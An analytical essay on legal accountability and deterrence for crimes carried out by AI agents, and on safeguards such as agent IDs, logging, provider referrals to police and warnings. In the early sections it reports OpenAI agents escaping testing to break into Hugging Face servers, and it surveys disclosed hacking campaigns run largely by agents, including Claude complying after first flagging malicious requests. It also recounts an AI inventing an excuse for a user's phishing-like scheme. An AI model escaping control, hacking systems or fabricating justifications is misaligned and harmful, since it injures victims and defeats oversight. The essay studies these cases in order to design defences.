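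This is close to Krook's first scenario, with a company as the principal. The company was easy to identify because OpenAI announced the incident itself. The forbidden act is also fairly clear, since a person who broke into the same servers could expect a criminal investigation. But prosecutors would lack proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts think a criminal case would be extremely hard to prove, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue only people who created models to commit crimes. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their own models, but the FBI had not announced an investigation.

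The first of two civil suits tests what California's new rule can achieve. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the AI agents, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

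But the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access, and banning one defence does not prove that a defendant acted knowingly. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The case may therefore depend on what people at OpenAI knew, even in a civil court.

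California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took an approach that depends less on this. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about what the company did before the attack. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. On this view, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive quoted in the Associated Press article that ABC News carried, similarly argued that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if they meant no harm.

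No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Bonta's strongest evidence may be that the attack was not an isolated case, since each earlier escape makes it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. His office says OpenAI admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

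The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could be a much stronger deterrent.

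Neither civil suit can send anyone to prison. California's complaint allows for up to 100 defendants not yet named, but OpenAI's employees currently face little personal risk from it. Florida, by contrast, sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. That suit did not involve AI agents, and its claims included negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026).

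## What offenders are doing with AI agents

Some people have deliberately used AI agents to commit crimes, whereas there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in at Hugging Face. What these offenders did and wrote provides a first test of the cost formula outside the laboratory.

Three claims about these offenders are easily confused but need different evidence. A single well-documented case can prove that offenders use AI agents. To show that offenders commit more crime because of AI agents, researchers need some idea of what the same people would have done without them. To show that feeling safer is the reason, researchers also need to know what those offenders believed about the risk. AI agents reduce effort as well as risk, and may let people commit crimes they lacked the skill for, so crime could rise even if offenders feared the police as much as ever.

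### Forum talk up to the end of 2025

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions on underground cybercrime forums. From a collection of more than 100 million posts, they selected 97,895 threads that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "generative" and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They closely examined 3,203 of these threads, including 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to coding with AI. The other 600 came from random samples, half of them spread across topics. The researchers said the threads picked by the model would have been "wholly misleading" on their own, because they made coding with AI look far more common than it was.

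Hughes and colleagues considered two possible futures for cybercrime. In a "stand-alone complex", one person would use AI agents to do the work of a gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots would help people write criminal software but leave the trade much as it was. They found traces of both, but little benefit for most offenders. Beginners got less from AI than from the ready-made tools already circulating on cybercrime forums, partly because they couldn't spot or fix the AI's mistakes. Skilled programmers saved some time, mostly on routine code. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents for the daily running of cybercrime, such as maintaining servers or collecting the proceeds.

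AI was more useful in trades that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Their operators had long tried to make bots look human, and AI helped them hide the regular patterns that reveal automation. This makes the offence less likely to be noticed, and so lowers r, the chance of finding the offender afterwards. But these users were mainly trying to stop websites from closing their accounts, which is a small sanction.

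AI also reduced the gain from some schemes, so b in the formula fell along with e. Romance scammers complained that chatbots were competing with them for victims. Spam website operators blamed falling income on Google's AI summaries, which answer searches without sending anyone to a website. Many of the new AI-based money-making schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

Forum members did not seem eager to replace one another with machines, either. New users valued company and shared identity as much as technical knowledge, and several complained about posts written by chatbots. So for some beginners, other offenders are part of the attraction of crime as well as a drawback, much as status was part of the attraction for the young people in Denver.

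These forums are open to anyone, so the posts come from people who are willing to talk openly. Professional groups use private channels, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, guides and tools for sale would have appeared on the forums. That argument is fair for most criminal software but weaker for AI agents, because anyone can subscribe to one directly. The researchers noticed that when people asked for certain automated tools, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own products.

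The study also stops in December 2025, and AI agents have improved quickly since. When the findings came out, the researchers told industry "don't panic yet", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. That advice was reasonable on the evidence up to 2025, but the cases from 2026 look different.

### Campaigns that AI agents carried out

Most of what the public knows about criminal use of AI agents in 2026 comes from AI providers, security companies and journalists. The table lists eight campaigns they disclosed, starting with the two best-known cases from 2025.

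| Disclosed | Campaign | What the AI agents did | People behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Broke into networks, made tactical and strategic decisions | Not named |
| November 2025 | Espionage against about 30 targets | Most of the work between choosing targets and removing data | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| February 2026 | Theft of Mexican tax and voter data | Ran over 5,000 commands in response to over 1,000 prompts | Unknown |
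| June 2026 | Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Almost all the hacking, often from vague orders | Probably one young man in Ethiopia |
| September 2026 | Data theft and extortion by suspected members of ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Known by aliases |
| September 2026 | Political hacking of at least 14 organisations | Scouted targets, reviewed code, checked findings | One French speaker |
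| September 2026 | Espionage against about 50 organisations | Searched for security flaws while their operators were away | Group in China, including two students |
| October 2026 | Break-ins at over 100 companies' websites | Carried out the break-ins | One Chinese speaker |

The 2025 extortion campaign affected health care providers and emergency services, among others, and the offender demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025). Anthropic, whose AI agent Claude Code carried out the attacks, described the case as a new stage in cybercrime because the agent acted on victims' networks instead of only giving advice.

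Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. People chose the targets, and Claude Code then explored the networks and decided what to try next. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) add in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that people also directed the final transfer of stolen files.

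The security company Gambit found that somebody used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies from December 2025 (Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026)). There were about five commands for each prompt, based on the number of commands in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, so people were still giving instructions frequently. Claude at first flagged the requests as malicious but later complied with them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but investigators had not linked the attack to any person, group or country when Tech Brew (2026) reported on it.

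The three September cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one theft, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it, collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another campaign in the report, linked to Russian intelligence, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it when they did.

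Even in these cases, Anthropic says people were heavily involved in choosing victims, reviewing what the AI agents had found and making money from it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Someone who picks a hospital as a target and sets the ransom lacks the distance from the act that lowered the moral cost, g, for people using the profit dial in the cheating experiments. These offenders were often vague about methods but clear about what they wanted. Their cases therefore give little support to the idea that vague instructions led honest people into crime. That effect is more likely to appear in padded expense claims, which hackers' forums and threat reports would not normally mention.

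Providers see only their own users, so their reports miss anyone running an open-weight model at home. They also miss anyone whose misuse looked like ordinary work. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". It also has mixed incentives, because reports of crime committed with Claude are embarrassing but advertise how capable the model is and how closely the company watches for misuse. WDBO, a news outlet, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Gambit sells protection against attacks like those it described.

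The claim that offenders use AI agents does not depend on any one company's account, however. In the June case, researchers recovered the agents' logs from a server. In October, a researcher watched the hacker at work for a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026).

### More crime, or the same crime done faster

The risk from malicious hackers who use AI appears to be growing. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the AI could contribute, and the possible damage. The share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

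The share of risky accounts can rise without any increase in the number of offenders. If 33 of 100 accounts in a sample are risky and the other 67 fall to 26, the share rises from 33% to 56%. The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they say better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the accounts still used AI for preparation. About 69% used it to develop malicious software or other tools. The 6.5% that used it to move between computers inside a victim's network had the highest risk scores.

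It is hard to say how much extra crime experienced criminals committed because of AI agents. ShinyHunters had carried out several large thefts, and its members might have attacked many of the same companies without agents, only more slowly. The June case is better evidence that agents add crime, because the offender seems to have lacked the skill to work alone. He had copied AI agents onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded his files and passed them to researchers at OALABS, who found records of more than 1,000 sessions. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports their conclusion that the agents supplied much of the structure and technical execution he appeared to lack. He probably could not have broken into 14 companies without them, but the logs contain no confirmation that he made money from the break-ins.

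Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, found that what offenders can achieve with AI still depends largely on their skill. It studied prompt logs and other files that hackers had left exposed online. Novices could produce malicious tools that worked to some extent, but struggled to improve them. One experienced mail operator with limited programming skills had AI build an entire bulk-mail system, then spent much of his time getting it to fix faults it had introduced.

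Finding AI on an offender's computer does not prove that it contributed to the offence. One of the people Talos studied had secretly installed software on other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines running it at once. He used AI across his servers to fix logins and schedule tasks, but none of the recovered conversations linked AI to the mining software.

The sources also disagree about how often models refuse. Forum users told one another that ways around guardrails had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails were holding back misuse on a large scale. Talos, however, found that most offenders persuaded models to comply without sophisticated methods. In the June case, the AI agents recorded only ten policy violations in over 1,000 sessions. Sampling may partly explain the disagreement, since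 people post on a forum when they are stuck, while long session logs come from people who got something to work.

The October campaign is the clearest example of how AI agents could increase crime without making it feel safer to commit. Researchers estimated that it cost about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is less than $50 per company, and the smallest ransom demanded in the 2025 extortion campaign would pay for 15 such campaigns. At that price, a hacker can afford to attack companies that would not have been worth a skilled person's time. The formula predicts more crime here because e has fallen, regardless of any change in p.

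AI could also push people towards crime by taking their jobs. Hughes and colleagues saw growing anxiety on the forums in 2025 about programmers losing work to AI, and suggest that such job losses may become AI's largest effect on cybercrime. In Becker's terms, a developer with no clients gives up less by spending time on fraud. If that developer used an AI agent to commit the fraud, researchers who counted only AI-assisted crimes would attribute to the agent an increase that unemployment had caused.

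### What offenders think about getting caught

None of these studies asked offenders whether an AI agent makes them feel safer. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing people from the forums, which would be the most direct way to find out. For now, the evidence comes from what offenders write to each other, what they type to AI systems and what precautions they take.

In early 2023 a forum member advertised a chatbot that would let anyone carry out illegal activities "without being traced" and without leaving home. (Hughes and colleagues reworded all their quotations to protect the writers.) The seller evidently thought that customers worried about being traced and that some would believe the promise, but it is unclear whether they did. Most discussion of such tools was speculation or requests for free access, and many reviewers found the tools useless. The developers of one well-known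 product later admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions.

Other forum users noted that police can use chatbots to watch what people do. The study does not count how many held this view, so it cannot show whether confidence or worry was more common. Much of the caution on the forums was about practical problems rather than the law. One member hesitated to use an AI-based attack because it might not work, and others feared that AI would erode their programming skills or fill their software with security holes.

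Offenders' precautions are better evidence than their talk, because precautions take effort. The French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let software use somebody's paid AI account, and mixed his requests in with the rightful owners'. Anthropic notes that the provider's records then point to the key's owner. A thief who did this would avoid much of the extra risk created by a hosted model's records, and the police might first contact an innocent customer.

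This suggests that at least some offenders don't feel safe with an ordinary account. But a stolen key also saves money and can be resold, so a thief who wasn't worried about the police would still want one. The groups behind several propaganda campaigns in the same report disguised their internet connections, used foreign phone numbers and switched between accounts. They may have feared identification, but they may equally have wanted to get back in after a ban or to reach a service that Anthropic does not offer in their country.

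The man in the June case had some cover, because one of his AI agents had previously belonged to a software developer and he kept copies of others he had stolen. But he revealed his identity when he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to it. He may have thought the sessions were private, or not considered it. Help Net Security does not report an arrest. This kind of research misses offenders who never make such mistakes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the hackers Talos studied had also exposed their files by accident. They are probably more careless than most.

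One of them, the mail operator, did ask about the law. He was sending messages to old addresses, many apparently from other companies' customer lists, to find out which still worked. The AI warned him that the plan was close to phishing, or tricking people with messages made to look as if they come from a company they deal with. He argued, then claimed the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. The AI accepted this without checking, told him "the ethical question evaporates" and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

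His scheme may not have been a crime, but the exchange shows another way AI could make it easier for people to justify wrongdoing to themselves. The AI gave him an excuse he had not thought of. A human employee could have done the same, but might have remembered where the addresses came from. The conversation also left a written record that he had heard the objection before he went ahead, which would make it harder for him to claim later that the problem had never occurred to him.

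Arrests might reveal more about motives, but few documented ones involve AI agents. On 4 December 2025, police in Osaka arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of personal data from more than 7 million customers of an internet café chain. The boy said he wanted to buy Pokémon cards, which explains what he hoped to gain but not how likely he thought he was to get caught. NJIT's *2026* uses the case to introduce a year of AI-assisted attacks, but stealing data with malicious code does not require an AI agent.

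Anthropic says that it banned accounts and shared information with the authorities where appropriate, but it reports no arrests in its September hacking cases. Some offenders may also face few consequences if they are identified. The two students in the espionage group attended a university in Hunan, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. If the Chinese authorities approve of the work, the two have little to fear from Anthropic's evidence. That is only a guess, though, since all the break-ins that the group carried out by hand targeted victims in China.

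Some principals who want plausible deniability still pay other people to provide it. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 political articles, switching political sides to suit whoever was paying. Investigators traced the websites to the agency through shared computers but could not confirm who its customers were. Claude had made the articles cheap to produce, but the agency shielded its customers from investigators.

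## Safeguards that restore the risks of wrongdoing

The French agency kept investigators from identifying its customers. Safeguards against the misuse of AI agents are meant to remove this kind of protection or restore other costs that delegation has lowered. In the worked example, a thief whose AI agent is hard to trace faces costs of 6 against a gain of 10, so safeguards must add 4 to offset the gain. Restoring the moral cost (g) from 2 to 3 adds only 1. Raising the chance of punishment (p) from 0.1 to about 0.23 adds the full 4, as does raising the sanction (s) from 30 to 70, though research on deterrence gives little reason to rely on heavier penalties.

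### Making people say what they want

An employee who tells an AI agent to recover as much as possible on an expense claim can get a false claim filed without personally writing the lie. The agent could instead be designed to stop before filing, point out that there is no receipt for the client dinner, and ask whether it took place and who came. A dishonest employee would then have to type a false answer or drop the claim. Having to type the lie restores some of the moral discomfort, and the false answer is much better evidence of intent than the original instruction.

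Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated far more when they set an AI's goal with a dial than when they gave it explicit rules. Removing an open goal setting should therefore reduce cheating. But the study did not test whether adding a confirmation question to the dial would make people back down, so its results support that safeguard only indirectly.

Small prompts to be honest have not always worked as hoped. A well-known 2012 study reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found signs of fabricated data. Answering a question about a particular dinner takes more effort than signing a declaration, because a dishonest employee has to invent an answer, but someone would need to test whether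 that is enough to prevent false claims.

Companies are selling AI agents that work towards open-ended goals. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on AI agents that have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects. Users give these "dots" goals and set rules for them, and a separate check takes place before they act. OpenAI presents the controls as a way to protect users' information and leave important decisions to them. A check designed for that purpose might stop an agent from defying its user but not from acting dishonestly on the user's behalf.

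Confirmation steps also stop working when people no longer read them. Someone who approves forty honest claims a month may click through the forty-first without reading it, and can later say so, which restores plausible deniability. The software also has to recognise that a step is questionable, and the AI agents that helped the fictional founder Marcus often did not. Even if the confirmation question works perfectly on the refund thief, it raises the costs only from 6 to 7. It is more promising for the employee, whose conscience may be the main obstacle to cheating.

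### Identity checks and agent identifiers

The simplest way to make offenders easier to identify is to ask customers for identification. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models in their own software. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 the company added identity checks for people who wanted fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but an ordinary ChatGPT account requires much less identification.

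Such identity checks make it harder to stay anonymous. OECD's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Mass Data Theft via Fake Accounts* (2026) describes Anthropic's allegation that three companies created over 24,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This would have been far harder if each account had required a different person's passport. But a thief can use an account that somebody else has verified. The political hacker who used stolen keys would have passed any identity check that the keys' owners had passed.

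An identity check also tells only the provider who the customer is. The shop that receives a false refund claim still doesn't know which provider to ask. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because one model serves many people at once. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that could link an action to an AI agent's user, its developer and its deployer, the company that runs it for customers. A scheme of this kind could handle refund fraud as follows:

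1. The thief opens an account with a deployer, which checks and records the thief's identity.
2. When the thief starts a task, the deployer creates an ID for that instance and notes which account it belongs to.
3. The deployer attaches the ID to every refund claim the AI agent sends.
4. The shop checks that the ID is genuine and stores it with the claim.
5. When the shop discovers that the parcels did arrive, it reports the ID. The deployer can stop that instance, and the police can ask for the name behind it.

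Safeguards can let investigators trace an AI agent to the customer it acts for without giving the shop the customer's name. The login tokens that software already uses only partly support this tracing, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). An OAuth token, which lets a program act for a user at a particular service, cannot link an AI agent's activity across different businesses. It also cannot connect an AI agent to others that it has created, so investigators may lose the trail when work passes between them.

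An ID could make punishment much more likely. Suppose the police have a 0.1 chance of finding the right account, and the other three steps (noticing the fraud, connecting the account to a person and proving what that person did) each have a 0.8 chance of success. The chance of punishment is then about 0.05. If an ID raises the chance of finding the account to 0.9, the chance of punishment rises to about 0.46.

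However, IDs only help if thieves have to use them. A shop with a separate channel for AI agents could turn away any without an ID, but an AI agent on a thief's own computer could fill in the form on the ordinary website instead. The principal in the matplotlib affair ran the AI agent with OpenClaw and was in effect its deployer, so there was no intermediary company that could have attached an ID to the attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that thieves could steal IDs, and that attackers could use IDs to target particular AI agents and their users.

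Existing standards for identifying AI agents do not reliably link them to a person. The Agent2Agent Protocol requires an AI agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details such as its identity, provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do (Ao and Wu, 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*). *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central company to issue them. A shop could use one to recognise an AI agent it had dealt with before. But unless something ties the identifier to a person, a thief could generate a new one after each fraud. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

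### Keeping records and sharing them

Investigators can't use an agent's ID to trace wrongdoing if the deployer has deleted the records linked to it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. These include systems for recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not an AI agent that files expenses. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Logs kept for only six months could also be gone by the time an annual audit uncovers a fraud.

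Providers can also share what they find with one another. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 misuse cases with industry partners and the authorities, where appropriate. This could expose offenders who divide their work between companies so that each provider sees only part of it, as the matplotlib principal claimed to do. It could also help a provider recognise someone whom another has banned. But if one company wrongly flags a customer, every other company could turn them away too, and the customer might never find out why.

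### When providers call the police

Providers can close an account quickly and without going to court, but this is a weak punishment because a person who can open another account loses very little. Providers can also report a user to the police, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how hard it is to decide when they should.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the German broadcaster DW, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for concerning behaviour, without telling the police. ChatGPT is a chatbot, but a provider also has to decide whether to close an account and tell the police when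 someone gives an AI agent worrying instructions.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

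OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it now, and that the company had begun refining its criteria with experts several months earlier, before the shooting. She did not mention re-examining accounts that reviewers had closed under the old criteria, although doing so might have brought this one back to their attention.

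The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public. It promised to improve that system and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current review process. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban.

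OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). O'Leary's letter says the company has hundreds of millions of users, which means roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. The company did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027. Staffing may be one obstacle, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

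A referral might have interrupted the Tumbler Ridge attack, but the threat of one would probably not have deterred Van Rootselaar. She shot herself afterwards, and a person who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. It is also unclear what the police would have done eight months before the attack about someone with no definite plan. The new criteria concern violence, so they would give OpenAI no reason to report a false refund claim, and p stays at 0.1 for the refund thief.

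Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI applied its threshold. In September 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over documents about its interactions with Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The province has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

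### People who may have meant nothing by it

A lower reporting threshold will catch more dangerous people, but also more people who pose no danger. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) says the arrest prevented potential harm. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which, if true, means neither side can see what he was responding to.

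Anthropic gave the police even less evidence in a San Francisco case. According to Common Dreams, the company reported that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The American Prospect says that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy, and calls this "pre-crime policing". A company can hardly ignore such a threat, but Anthropic was judging one against its own chief executive, which is a good reason to let someone else read the evidence.

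Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports by Anthropic within six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for making them. A published threshold would help users understand the risk, but it would also show a careful offender what to avoid typing. Edelson quotes OpenAI's concern that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

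### Warnings at the moment of intent

All these measures deter only people who know about them. The police have tried a more direct approach with "booters", websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. The customer chooses a target and software carries out the attack, so booters are a fairly close precedent for delegating harm to an AI agent.

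*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured how interventions affected the number of attacks. The table shows the five interventions that were followed by a significant worldwide fall in attacks, after adjusting for the season and the underlying trend.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
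| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Britain's National Crime Agency also tried deterrence without arrests. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning young people in Britain who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States, with trend slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 on the study's scale. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks in Britain stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

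This was not a randomised trial. The researchers counted attacks on British addresses and assumed that many of the attackers were British too, which is plausible because gamers often attack each other. The adverts started within days of the vDOS sentencing in Britain. But the researchers estimated that the sentencing reduced British attacks for only three weeks, so it does not easily explain a trend that stayed flat for about eight months.

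The adverts may have worked partly by correcting the belief that booters are legal. Many booters claim to be lawful, and Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2020) that would-be customers are all too eager to believe it. The National Crime Agency has since run more adverts, and says that "perceived anonymity" is part of what makes booters easy to use. It has also set up fake booter websites, and according to The Record, the agency or the police contact the British users and warn them. Anyone who has heard about the fake sites can't be sure that a booter is real.

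In a randomised trial reported in 2022, Jeremy Prichard, a criminologist in Tasmania, and his colleagues built a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography and measured how many young men tried to enter it. Of the 100 who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter. Another 319 first saw one of four warnings, some about harm and others about the law or the ability of the police to trace visitors, and 51% tried to enter. With groups of this size, the true reduction is probably between 12 and 32 percentage points.

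The men in that trial were looking for material that was close to illegal but not clearly illegal. Pornhub, a pornography website, tried a warning and a chatbot on British users who searched for sexual images of children. In a 2024 evaluation, researchers found that in 82% of sessions that triggered the warning once, the user did not appear to search for such material again. The evaluation had no comparison group without the warning, so some of these users might have stopped anyway. Others might have continued on another website.

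### Would a warning work on someone with an AI agent?

A provider is well placed to give such a warning because it sees the request when the user makes it. It can also make the warning specific, for example by telling a user who asks for false refund claims that the provider keeps the conversation and links it to their account. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

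However, the warning has to appear while the user is present. Someone searching for a booter has already decided what they want, and the advert appears beside the results. An employee who asks an AI agent to recover as much as possible has typed nothing that would trigger a warning, and may be away when the agent later reaches the questionable step. In that case, the warning would have to be part of the confirmation question.

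A warning and a confirmation question could be more effective together than either alone. In the experiment by Pickett and others, information about arrest rates moved people's estimates of the risk by up to 10 points on average. If a warning raises the thief's estimate from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected sanction rises to 6 and the total cost to 9, which is still less than the gain of 10. A confirmation question that restores the moral cost to 3 raises the total only to 7. With both, the total cost is 10, so the thief no longer has a reason to go ahead.

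That effect may fade if nothing follows the warning, because each unpunished claim would lower the thief's estimate of the risk again. A truthful warning also tells careful offenders that a hosted model keeps records, which could lead them to run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider would receive those records.

### Privacy and lawful use

Honest people also have reasons to dislike these safeguards. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how many people reacted with anger when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and could report users who threatened others. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their worst moods. If a company keeps these conversations for the police, hackers and divorce lawyers could get them too.

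Some people will stop asking lawful questions. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, reported in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles about terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In Prichard's trial, the website claimed to offer a kind of pornography that is generally legal, so the warning may have turned people away from material they were entitled to see. A warning might also deter a novelist researching a poisoning or a nurse asking about overdoses.

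The safeguards differ in how much they intrude. Under the ID scheme, the shop sees a code, the deployer knows the name, and the police can get the name if they have legal grounds. Nobody has to read conversations in advance. Scanning for dangerous users requires software to analyse what people type and staff to read some of it. This intrusion is easier to justify for a planned shooting than for a padded expense claim, because an employer can check the receipts.

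### Offenders who go elsewhere

People determined to misuse AI can look for a product with fewer safeguards. Ao and Wu point out that safeguards already differ among hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic each set some rules that customers can't change, Google lets software developers adjust several of its filters, and xAI puts more emphasis on user control. An offender can also move to an open-weight model. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that kept working after Anthropic banned the account because it also ran on models on its operator's own premises.

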